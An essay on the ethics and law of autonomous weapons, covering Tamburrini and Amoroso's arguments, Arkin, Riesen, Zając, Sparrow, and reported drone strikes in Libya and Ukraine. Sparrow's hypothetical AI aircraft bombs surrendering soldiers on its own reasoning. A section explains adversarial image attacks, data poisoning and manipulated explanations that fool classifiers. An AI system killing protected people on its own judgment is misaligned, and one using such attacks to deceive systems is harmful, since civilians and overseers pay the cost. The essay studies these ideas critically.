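# Autonomous weapons and the ethics of military AI: Tamburrini's position and the wider debate

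## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the rules it is judged by

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further human intervention. One example is Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, which is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait in the air before it strikes. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, it can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and no operator has to do anything after activation. When it detects a radar's emissions, it dives onto the source. Rešlová's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that troops often switch their radars off to hide from weapons of this kind, which is why the ability to wait is useful. The crew that launches a Harpy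 knows what sort of object it will hit and roughly where, but not which radar it will hit or exactly when.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, trace the dispute over such weapons to two roboticists. Ronald Arkin argued from 2004 that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger. Noel Sharkey answered that no foreseeable technology supported this hope, and that fighting between machines could become too fast for humans to control. The debate still centres on four worries that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out in 2013: machines may be unable to follow the laws of war, leave nobody responsible for unlawful killings, affront human dignity, and make war more likely. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under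 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

Guglielmo Tamburrini is professor of the philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II, and he has written much of his work on weapons with Daniele Amoroso, who teaches international law at Cagliari. Both take a side in the debate as members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey co-founded in 2009 and which helped prepare the way for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

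### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense wrote the most influential definition in 2012, in its Directive 3000.09. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition considers only whether the weapon can select a target and attack it, the two tasks that the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the critical functions. It applies regardless of how intelligent the machine is or how engineers built it.

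The Red Cross uses nearly the same test. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, it explained that the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target (for the Harpy, a radar signal). The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

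Britain's Ministry of Defence used a far more demanding definition. Under its 2011 doctrine, which it kept in 2017, an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of working out for itself how to bring about the desired result. No weapon does this, and nobody can say when one will. In the lecture slides *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Tamburrini (2017) pointed out that, under this definition, the diplomats in Geneva had spent years discussing only futuristic weapons. A House of Lords committee called the definition "out of step" with the rest of the world.

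Amoroso and Tamburrini find two further faults in it. The ministry labelled all existing systems "automated", meaning that they follow predefined rules in response to sensor inputs. But engineers train machine-learning systems on examples instead of writing such rules, so these systems fit neither of the ministry's categories. The ministry also held that anyone who knows an automated weapon's rules can foresee what it will do. This is true on a test range but not in a city, where the surroundings change and an enemy is trying to cause surprises.

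The philosopher Robert Sparrow looked for a middle position. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose among them without human oversight, and that is complex enough that, "even when it is functioning perfectly", some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. Sparrow himself called this definition rough and ready. Amoroso and Tamburrini like the intuition but ask whether he means physical complexity, computational complexity or the complexity of the environment, and how anyone would measure it.

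The definitions sort existing weapons quite differently:

| Weapon | What it does | US and Red Cross | British | Sparrow (likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Intercepts short-range rockets | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx (US) | Defends warships against incoming missiles | Yes | No | No |
| Brimstone (UK), in one of its modes | Finds and attacks tanks within a set area | Yes | No | Debatable |
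| Super aEgis II (South Korea) | Stands guard, armed, at the border with North Korea | Yes | No | Debatable |
| Harpy NG (Israel) | Waits for radars and dives onto them | Yes | No | Debatable |
| Landmine | Explodes when something sets it off | Arguably | No | No |

The differences among these weapons explain why Tamburrini and Amoroso treat the US wording as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition. If a person still selects or approves each target, the weapon fails the condition and does not raise the problem. Weapons that meet it may or may not be objectionable. Iron Dome meets it, but no government has challenged its autonomy in international forums, since it shoots at rockets. The Harpy NG also meets it and worries them a good deal, because it stays up for hours and can detect little except radar, while civilians may wander into the area. The Harpy is also an awkward case for Sparrow,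 because it is a fairly simple machine and so complexity cannot be the whole source of the trouble.

The two authors therefore stop looking for a perfect definition and ask how much human control each weapon needs. That seems the right approach, although anyone drafting a prohibition still has to say which of the weapons that meet the US condition it would ban.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone carries the explosive. This software merges sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike. The proposal is reasonable, because the selection need not happen aboard the drone. But it makes autonomous weapons harder to distinguish from decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to a person.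 The same program could count as either, depending on whether somebody has to approve its output.

### Five levels of control

To describe the sharing of work between person and machine, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of Sharkey's. It appears with the same five steps in their 2020 review and in an earlier working paper from 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*:

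- **L1.** A person selects and engages the targets and starts every attack.
- **L2.** A program proposes alternative targets, and a person chooses which of them to attack.
- **L3.** A program selects the target, but no attack happens until a person approves it.
- **L4.** A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises, with the power to override its choices and abort.
- **L5.** A program selects targets and starts attacks according to goals that people fixed when they planned or activated the mission. Nobody is involved after that.

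The US condition begins at L4. An L4 weapon fires if the person overseeing it does nothing, whereas an L3 weapon does not. Amoroso and Tamburrini place Phalanx, Iron Dome and a German counterpart, MANTIS, at L4. The Harpy NG, as they describe it, works at L5, though people still choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch.

A level describes a particular use of a weapon more than the machine itself. South Korea's SGR-A1, another sentry gun, identifies and tracks possible targets to help a human decide. Tamburrini notes that operators can also enable the same gun to fire without a prior human command.

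### The law and the two kinds of moral argument

Two bodies of law apply to war. The law on starting wars, *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may use force. Under the UN Charter, it may do so in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The law on fighting wars, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how the war is fought. It binds both sides equally, so a soldier in an aggressor's army does not break it by attacking enemy tanks. Most of the legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns the law on fighting wars. The law on starting wars is relevant to the fear that states will go to war more readily if they can send robots.

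Autonomous weapons are judged mainly by three duties in humanitarian law. The Turkish broadcaster Anews set them out in a November 2026 explainer and noted that they already bind anyone who uses one.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, and to spare civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to limit that harm, including calling off an attack when the facts change.

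Of the three rules, distinction is the easiest for the Harpy to satisfy, since an enemy air-defence radar is a military object and very little else gives off the same signal. Proportionality is harder, because a radar beside a block of flats emits the same waves as one in an empty field, and the Harpy's sensor does not detect the flats. Precaution is harder still, because an area that was empty at launch may be full of people eight hours later, when nobody is watching. A commander can reduce the danger by choosing a remote area and a shorter flight, but these precautions are taken in advance and rely on a forecast.

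Many critics think a weapon could satisfy all three duties and still be wrong to use. Their arguments are either deontological, appealing to duties and rights that hold whatever the overall results, or consequentialist, appealing to expected results. Suppose a robotic sentry killed half as many civilians as the soldiers who used to guard the same border. On a narrow consequentialist view, which counts only what happens on the battlefield, that is a reason to install it. On a wide view, one must also count the effects on peace and security, such as arms races or the spread of the technology to terrorist groups, and these may outweigh the benefit. A deontologist can object even if both views favour the sentry, for example by arguing that a human being must weigh each decision to kill.

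### The record of use

Until recently, the autonomous weapons in service were mostly defensive. In its 2021 statement, the Red Cross said armed forces were using them mainly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close human supervision.

That same year, a UN panel of experts reported on a 2020 offensive in Libya in which forces of the UN-backed government, using Turkish equipment, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, either under manual control or by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

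The passages that Rešlová reprints do not establish that robots hunted people on their own, although several news outlets concluded that this might have happened for the first time. The panel joins the weapons with "or", which leaves open which one attacked whom, and a drone that can attack offline has not necessarily done so. Journalists applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces in general, but in context it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought nobody knew, and pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers had taken part in the same fighting. STM, the maker, advertises on-board machine learning that works against vehicles and persons, but a sales brochure is not proof that it does.

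The evidence from Ukraine is much better. Both armies there jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely piloted drones never reach their targets, and onboard software is one remedy. Usually an operator picks a target and the software steers the drone for the last seconds of the flight, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that struck a probable Russian tank in November 2025 after losing contact with its operator. A person had selected the tank, so the strike does not meet the US condition.

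Claims about how well last-mile guidance works come mostly from interested parties. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and it maintains that a human decides on each use, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law says its module, priced from $150, raises hit rates by a factor of two to five.

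Russia's V2U drone goes further. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War was still sceptical about such weapons, publishing a report titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025). Ten months later, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) judged that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian technicians had taken apart V2Us and found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Observers had also seen V2Us fly through jamming, pick targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings.

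"Likely" is the right word because Bondar worked from open sources and interviews, and the technical analysis comes from one side in the war. A missing antenna proves that nobody was steering, but a drone without one might be flying to fixed coordinates, so the evidence for target selection is the drone's observed behaviour. The date is also uncertain. Russia has flown the V2U in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, but Salon dates the variants without communications equipment to late 2025.

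The best-documented case so far is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when Russian operators launched about half a dozen small drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. Hindustan Times reports that the drones carried cameras but gave off no radio signals and had no equipment for contacting a pilot. In the wreckage of two of them, investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that sells from $249. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing what the drone had been trained to attack. One drone's software probably picked out the station's propane tanks, but the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Three of them died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Bondar called it the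 first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

Most of these details come from a single New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Several outlets repeated it, but their reports are not independent evidence. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its own, but that does not establish what the software did.

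Sources also disagree over what to call the strike. Ruberry (2026) treated it as fully autonomous in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Salon described a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", because people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. The classification depends on what counts as the target. People selected it if it was the station, but the software selected it if it was a particular tank, which would put the attack at L5. Treating the tank as the target fits the Red Cross definition better, since no one had designated an object and the drone was looking for a match to a category. Under the old British doctrine, the drone was not an autonomous weapon. The deaths followed from a failure to clear a building, not from a wrong choice of target, although nobody could have called the drone off without a radio link.

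Other reports rely on officials' word. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had lately tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. If he is right, Ukraine carried out the first such killings. His account is an admission of sorts, which makes it more credible, but outsiders have no wreckage to examine.

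Little is on the public record outside this war. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but it credited the software with planning flight paths under jamming, not with selecting targets. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to acknowledge that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", while an official insisted that its present AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

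Even in Ukraine, nobody has a reliable count of autonomous weapons. Salon estimates that drones with any AI targeting or guidance make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have launched. Counting the ones that select their own targets would be harder, because a last-mile drone and a self-targeting one can share an airframe, camera and computer and differ only in their software. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell which kind they had because the Russians had left the module unencrypted.

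## Can machines comply with the laws of war?

Ronald Arkin's hope that robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers owes as much to a low opinion of soldiers as to a high opinion of robots. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, set out the argument in 2010. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and training has not stopped them.
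2. They do so largely out of fear, anger, revenge and exhaustion, which engineers need not build into a machine.
3. Machines will have better sensors than people and will combine more information before they fire.
4. Machines could therefore, in time, obey the law better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin expects robots to be better than the soldiers they replace, though not perfect. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because the army loses only equipment if it is destroyed. It also has no dead friends to avenge, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

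For the first step, he relies on an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army surgeon general's office conducted in Iraq in late summer 2006.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
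| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, and 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people, which supports Arkin's second step as well as his first.

The figures are grim, but they are not a count of war crimes. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that "mistreatment" meant stealing from a noncombatant, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, and did not include killing. Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops with hostile attitudes had not acted on them. She was right to distinguish attitudes from actions, but her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated somebody.

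Soldiers can also improve, so a robot that complies with the laws of war better than the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform better-trained ones. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (2026) summarises a field study in which Warner and colleagues gave troops ethics training in the middle of a deployment. The troops afterwards reported less unethical behaviour.

The second step also has a gap. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, forcing a population to comply, and strategic usefulness. He remarks that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but a commander who has these motives could still use a robot to empty a village.

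Several of the advantages do not depend on autonomy. Better sensors can also help a person make the decision, and a remotely piloted drone can also wait before firing. Arkin suggests that robots could watch soldiers and report their crimes, but an unarmed robot could do that. The advantages that do require full autonomy are speed, freedom from the operator's emotions, and the ability to keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

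Arkin acknowledges several difficulties. Somebody has to translate the law into a form that a machine can reason with, guarantee that the machine stays within it, and make clear who is responsible for the result. Perhaps the hardest task is getting the machine to tell combatants from noncombatants. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he described his laboratory's work, which the US Army partly funded, as baby steps towards a solution, with a prototype tested in simulation. He expected machines to outdo soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states. He did not intend them for counterinsurgency as it was then fought, which is awkward because his survey data come from a counterinsurgency. If the machines succeeded, he thought there might even be a moral duty to use them.

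### Tamburrini's answer

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, compare the machine with a competent and conscientious soldier, whereas Arkin compares it with soldiers as they actually behave. A machine could meet Arkin's standard and fail the stricter one, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference. Arkin's standard is the natural one for predicting how many civilians will die. The stricter standard fits the law better, because the duty of precaution requires every feasible step to spare civilians, and an army cannot excuse a careless attack by pointing out that other soldiers are worse.

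The two authors doubted that machines would meet the stricter standard in the foreseeable future. Many fighters wear no uniform, so a weapon would have to identify them by their behaviour. It would have to recognise a gesture of surrender from any angle, detect that a wounded man has stopped fighting, and determine whether a civilian has joined the fighting or somebody is faking.

On proportionality, they imagine a commander choosing between an attack with a large military gain and many civilian deaths, and a weaker attack that would probably harm no civilians. The commander judges the first attack lawful but refrains, knowing that the killings would wreck the troops' morale and lose the war in the long run. They say no foreseeable machine could make that judgement. They may be right, but this is a poor example for proportionality, because the commander has already found the attack lawful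 and the judgement the machine lacks is a military one.

A better argument concerns timing. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the laws of war, had suggested that commanders could program a weapon in advance with the amount of civilian harm each kind of target would justify. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, replied that the duty of proportionality continues until the attack is over. A tank may have great military value when the weapon takes off and very little an hour later, when the tank's unit has retreated. If people update the values during the attack, the weapon is hardly autonomous any more, and if the machine does, it needs much more sophisticated software than Schmitt described.

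Tamburrini's more general objection is that an average error rate can hide much higher rates in particular conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine errs in 20 of 1,000 attacks, a rate of 2%. It made 950 of the attacks in open country, with 1 error, and 50 in towns, with 19 errors. A commander about to send it into a town should expect it to err 38% of the time, so the overall figure of 2% is misleading. Testers can measure the error rate in towns separately, but there will always be finer differences that nobody thought to measure, and an enemy will look for them.

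### How a small change to an image misleads a machine

People make mistakes in towns too. Tamburrini worries more that machines make mistakes no person would, and that an enemy can cause these mistakes deliberately.

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible label, such as "bus" or "ostrich", and outputs the label with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples to output the correct label. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, recount two well-known failures. In one, researchers slightly altered pictures of school buses, and a network classified them as ostriches. In the other, a network classified turtles as rifles.

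A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 255, and the network scores it 10 points higher as a bus than as an ostrich. Changing any one number by 1 changes that lead by only 0.0001 points. But an attacker who knows whether raising or lowering each number reduces the lead can change all 150,000 at once. The lead then falls by 15 points and the network labels the bus an ostrich, though no number has changed by more than 1. Random noise of the same size would change the lead by only about 0.04 points, because most of the effects would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but over such small changes they behave enough like one for the attack to work. A network can therefore do very well in ordinary tests, even on noisy images, and still fail when somebody tries to fool it.

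The trick also works outside the laboratory. Researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the lighting on a stop sign in a way that people could hardly see, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. Attackers can also "poison" a system by corrupting the data it learns from, or probe a finished system to extract information about its training data. An army that captures a system and recovers an unencrypted computer like those at Zaporizhzhia can also search it for weaknesses.

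A weapon that mistook a bus for an ostrich would not fire on it. The turtle example is more worrying because the network classified something harmless as a threat. An enemy usually has more reason to disguise tanks as buses than buses as tanks, which is a military problem rather than a legal one. But it might also want to draw fire onto civilians and blame the attacker, or to make the weapons fire on their own side.

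A person who could see why the machine had chosen a target might catch such errors. But a network's decisions depend on a vast number of internal values that an operator cannot interpret, which is why people call it opaque or a black box. Engineers have built add-ons that try to explain these decisions, but attackers can manipulate the explanations too. In one study that Amoroso and colleagues describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The system still classified it as a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background.

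### Which of these claims still hold

All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and none tested a weapon. They show that a kind of error is possible, but not how often it occurs in systems of late 2026.

Tamburrini's claims about recognizing ordinary objects are now his most outdated. In 2017 he and Amoroso quoted a roboticist's 2011 remark that drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush at noon. Everyday vision software now does this easily, and Russia's V2U apparently finds targets with a cheap onboard computer. But recognizing an object is a different task from judging whether a man with raised hands is surrendering, or whether a farmer with a rifle has joined the fighting. Better object recognition does not prove that a weapon can make these judgments, and armies seldom publish tests that would show whether it can.

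Current systems are very probably still vulnerable to altered images. Amoroso and colleagues argued in 2022 that no patch existed because the fault lay in deep learning itself (the training of many-layered networks), which current systems still use. Engineers can train a network on altered images, which makes known attacks harder but does not guarantee protection against new ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to develop better defences in 2019. A weapon that combines a camera with radar and heat sensors should also be harder to fool than a program analysing a single photograph. It was fair to warn that the problem had no complete cure, but that does not show that every current weapon is easy to deceive.

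Large networks also remain opaque. Researchers can now explain parts of what a network does, but they cannot fully explain how it reached a particular output. People disagree about how much this matters. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that, under some restricted conditions, the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not make their use immoral. That seems right where little can go wrong, for example far out at sea. The paper nevertheless favours prohibiting weapons that nobody supervises.

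### When a person checks the machine

Even if engineers overcome most of these problems and a machine errs less than a soldier, it is not obvious that the machine should replace the soldier. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, a person deciding alone wrongly attacks a protected target 40 times, and a machine does so 20 times. If a person checks each of the machine's choices before it fires, an attentive checker catches 15 of the 20 errors, leaving 5, while a hurried one catches 2, leaving 18. The attentive checker also wrongly blocks 5% of the 980 lawful attacks, and the hurried one blocks 1%.

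| Who decides | Unlawful attacks | Lawful attacks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | Not counted |
| Machine alone | 20 | 0 |
| Machine with attentive checker | 5 | 49 |
| Machine with hurried checker | 18 | About 10 |

The machine is twice as good as the person in every version of this example. Yet removing the person quadruples the number of unlawful attacks in one version and hardly changes the number in another. Arkin's comparison of machine with soldier leaves out the option of using both.

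Blocking attacks can also lead to civilian deaths. If each unlawful attack kills one civilian, and one in ten of the blocked attacks would have saved one, perhaps by destroying a rocket launcher, the attentive checker prevents 15 deaths but allows about 5 others. If one in three would have saved a civilian, the checker allows about 16, and slightly fewer civilians die when the machine operates alone. Iron Dome is close to the second case, because wrongly blocking an interception lets a rocket through. Blocking an attack usually does much less harm when a Harpy-like weapon is looking for a radar that will still be there tomorrow.

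The number of errors a checker catches depends on working conditions. If the checker judged every case independently, with the 4% error rate of the person deciding alone, they would miss fewer than one of the machine's 20 errors. Real checkers often look at the same blurred image as the machine, have seconds to decide, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. But people can notice some errors at a glance, such as a bus labelled as something else, and human doubt has stopped false alarms of nuclear attack from going further. Tamburrini therefore wants a person as a fail-safe, to catch errors that the engineers' safeguards miss.

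The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. 500 drones with the same software can all make the same mistake in one afternoon, whereas tired soldiers make different mistakes in different places.

None of this proves that a human must always check the machine's decisions. When jamming cuts the radio link, such a check may be impossible, and the commander has to choose between using the machine unchecked, using a cruder weapon such as artillery, and not attacking. The machine may well be the best of these options for civilians, or the attack may not be worth making. The machine's better average performance is relevant to that choice but not enough to decide it.

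### A moratorium instead of a permanent ban

Tamburrini accepts that this argument against autonomy would no longer hold if tests one day showed that checkers added nothing. In *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he found "overwhelming support" in the technical obstacles for a moratorium, meaning a halt to development, production and deployment until the technology is mature enough to satisfy the law. Until then, he wrote, commanders ought to refuse to use such weapons unless the risk of breaking the law is sufficiently low. A year later Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that machines' failure to comply is a contingent fact that may change, so it cannot justify an unconditional ban. They confined the moratorium to lethal weapons in settings where distinction and proportionality raise serious problems.

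Amoroso makes the same concession when he discusses a test proposed by two American lawyers, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. A machine would pass if an observer could not tell it from a human being by how well it obeyed the laws of war. Amoroso grants that a machine might pass some day, though he expected that day to be very distant. AI has improved so fast since 2017 that his estimate deserves less confidence now. But as long as a machine might pass eventually, anyone who wants a permanent ban has to rely on other arguments, such as those about responsibility, dignity or the danger to peace.

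Arkin also supported a moratorium, but only on deployment. He wanted armies to wait until the weapons met international standards, while scientists kept looking for ways to protect civilians. Tamburrini's halt covers development as well. This makes compliance hard to assess, because somebody has to build a weapon, or most of one, to find out whether it complies. Engineers could learn some of this by testing target recognition on unarmed machines.

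Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Colorado, argued for continued development in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He starts from Bradley Strawser's argument that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and so should use drones if they do the job as well as crewed aircraft. Riesen adds two other risks, psychological harm and the burden of guilt. A drone pilot in Nevada can suffer trauma despite being safe from enemy fire. Riesen concludes that the state should use an autonomous weapon to spare the pilot even if it obeyed the law only as well as the average weapon with a person in control.

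Riesen's principle applies only when the safer technology works as well as the alternatives, and one alternative is a machine with an attentive checker. In the example above, removing that checker would spare a few people distress but allow 15 more unlawful attacks. It is hard to see how a duty to protect soldiers' minds could justify this, although Riesen's argument is stronger where the checker catches almost no unlawful attacks.

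Riesen's second argument is that robots could spare enemy lives. He holds that armies should use non-lethal means when they can do so without undue risk to their troops, and robots make this possible much more often because they can take fire in place of soldiers. John Canning, for example, has imagined a machine that would destroy people's weapons and leave the people alone. The argument is attractive, but Riesen admits that it applies equally to remotely controlled robots. It supports autonomy only where remote control is unavailable or too hard on the operators. He concludes only that the moral gains are large enough to make a ban premature, and leaves open whether the weapons should be used, all things considered.

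Zając (2024), a philosopher who opposes a universal ban, divides the burden of proof between the two sides. Supporters of autonomous weapons must show, through rigorous tests in realistic conditions, that each design complies with the law, and he suspects that many designs based on machine learning would fail. Opponents who claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply must defend a position that a single counterexample would refute.

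Zając gives the example of uncrewed fighters that attack only aircraft, in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Earlier writers had used a battleship on the high seas, but Amoroso replied that even there the enemy's sailors might be wounded or surrendering, so the weapon would still have to recognise people whom the law protects. Zając's example avoids this objection because, he argues, crews in modern air combat beyond visual range can surrender only by bailing out, and the fighter does not shoot at parachutes.

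The counterexample refutes the claim that compliance is impossible. It is weaker against Tamburrini, whose argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it works only if the airspace is in fact closed. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner they mistook for a military aircraft. Zając would reply that sending any weapon into the wrong place is wrong, but the commander still needs evidence that it is the right place.

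For objections that do not depend on compliance, Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. He argues that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and that asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a useful weapon puts people in danger. He assumes that autonomous weapons will bring a large military advantage. Heavy jamming in combat has made that more plausible, at least for some uses, and he is right that a ban needs reasons that can outweigh that advantage. But opponents could still meet this burden, and the weapons' supporters have a burden of their own.

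That burden is substantial. By a standard rule of statistics, showing with 95% confidence that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials must also resemble future battles, and an enemy who learns how the weapon detects targets will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover. Passing such a test for closed airspace would justify little confidence in how the weapon would perform in a city, so each weapon would need separate permission for each setting.

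## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Even a weapon that had passed 3,000 trials would sometimes kill people it should have spared. A court can try a soldier who does this knowingly, but if a machine does what would be a crime for a person, there may be nobody a court could fairly convict. This is called a responsibility gap. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons.

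### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument runs as follows:

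1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot justly answer for a target that the machine chose.
3. The commander cannot either.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. An army therefore may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families have a right to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the laws of war would collapse if prosecutors could never identify a culprit. He allows for accidents, since the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he suggests that anti-personnel mines are already among them.

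The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if the makers warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, the army accepted that risk when it used the weapon. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after the children leave home.

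Whether the commander is responsible is a harder question. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks a truly autonomous weapon is different because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. In his view, blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

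Sparrow argues that punishing the machine itself would have to make it suffer, in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers, because the machine would be a soldier too.

So the argument depends on a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough to bear it. Sparrow's real example of such an agent is the child soldier, who makes decisions that no adult controls and yet doesn't fully understand their moral weight. The example also suggests how to assign responsibility. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen, so a court can punish the recruiter for putting them in the field, whatever they do there.

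Sparrow concedes that an army could declare the commanding officer responsible. He therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He also wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. So his argument does not cover the Harpy, and it probably does not cover the V2U, since matching camera images to a list of targets is very different from acting on beliefs and values. Software that plans a mission and weighs reasons would be closer to what he had in mind.

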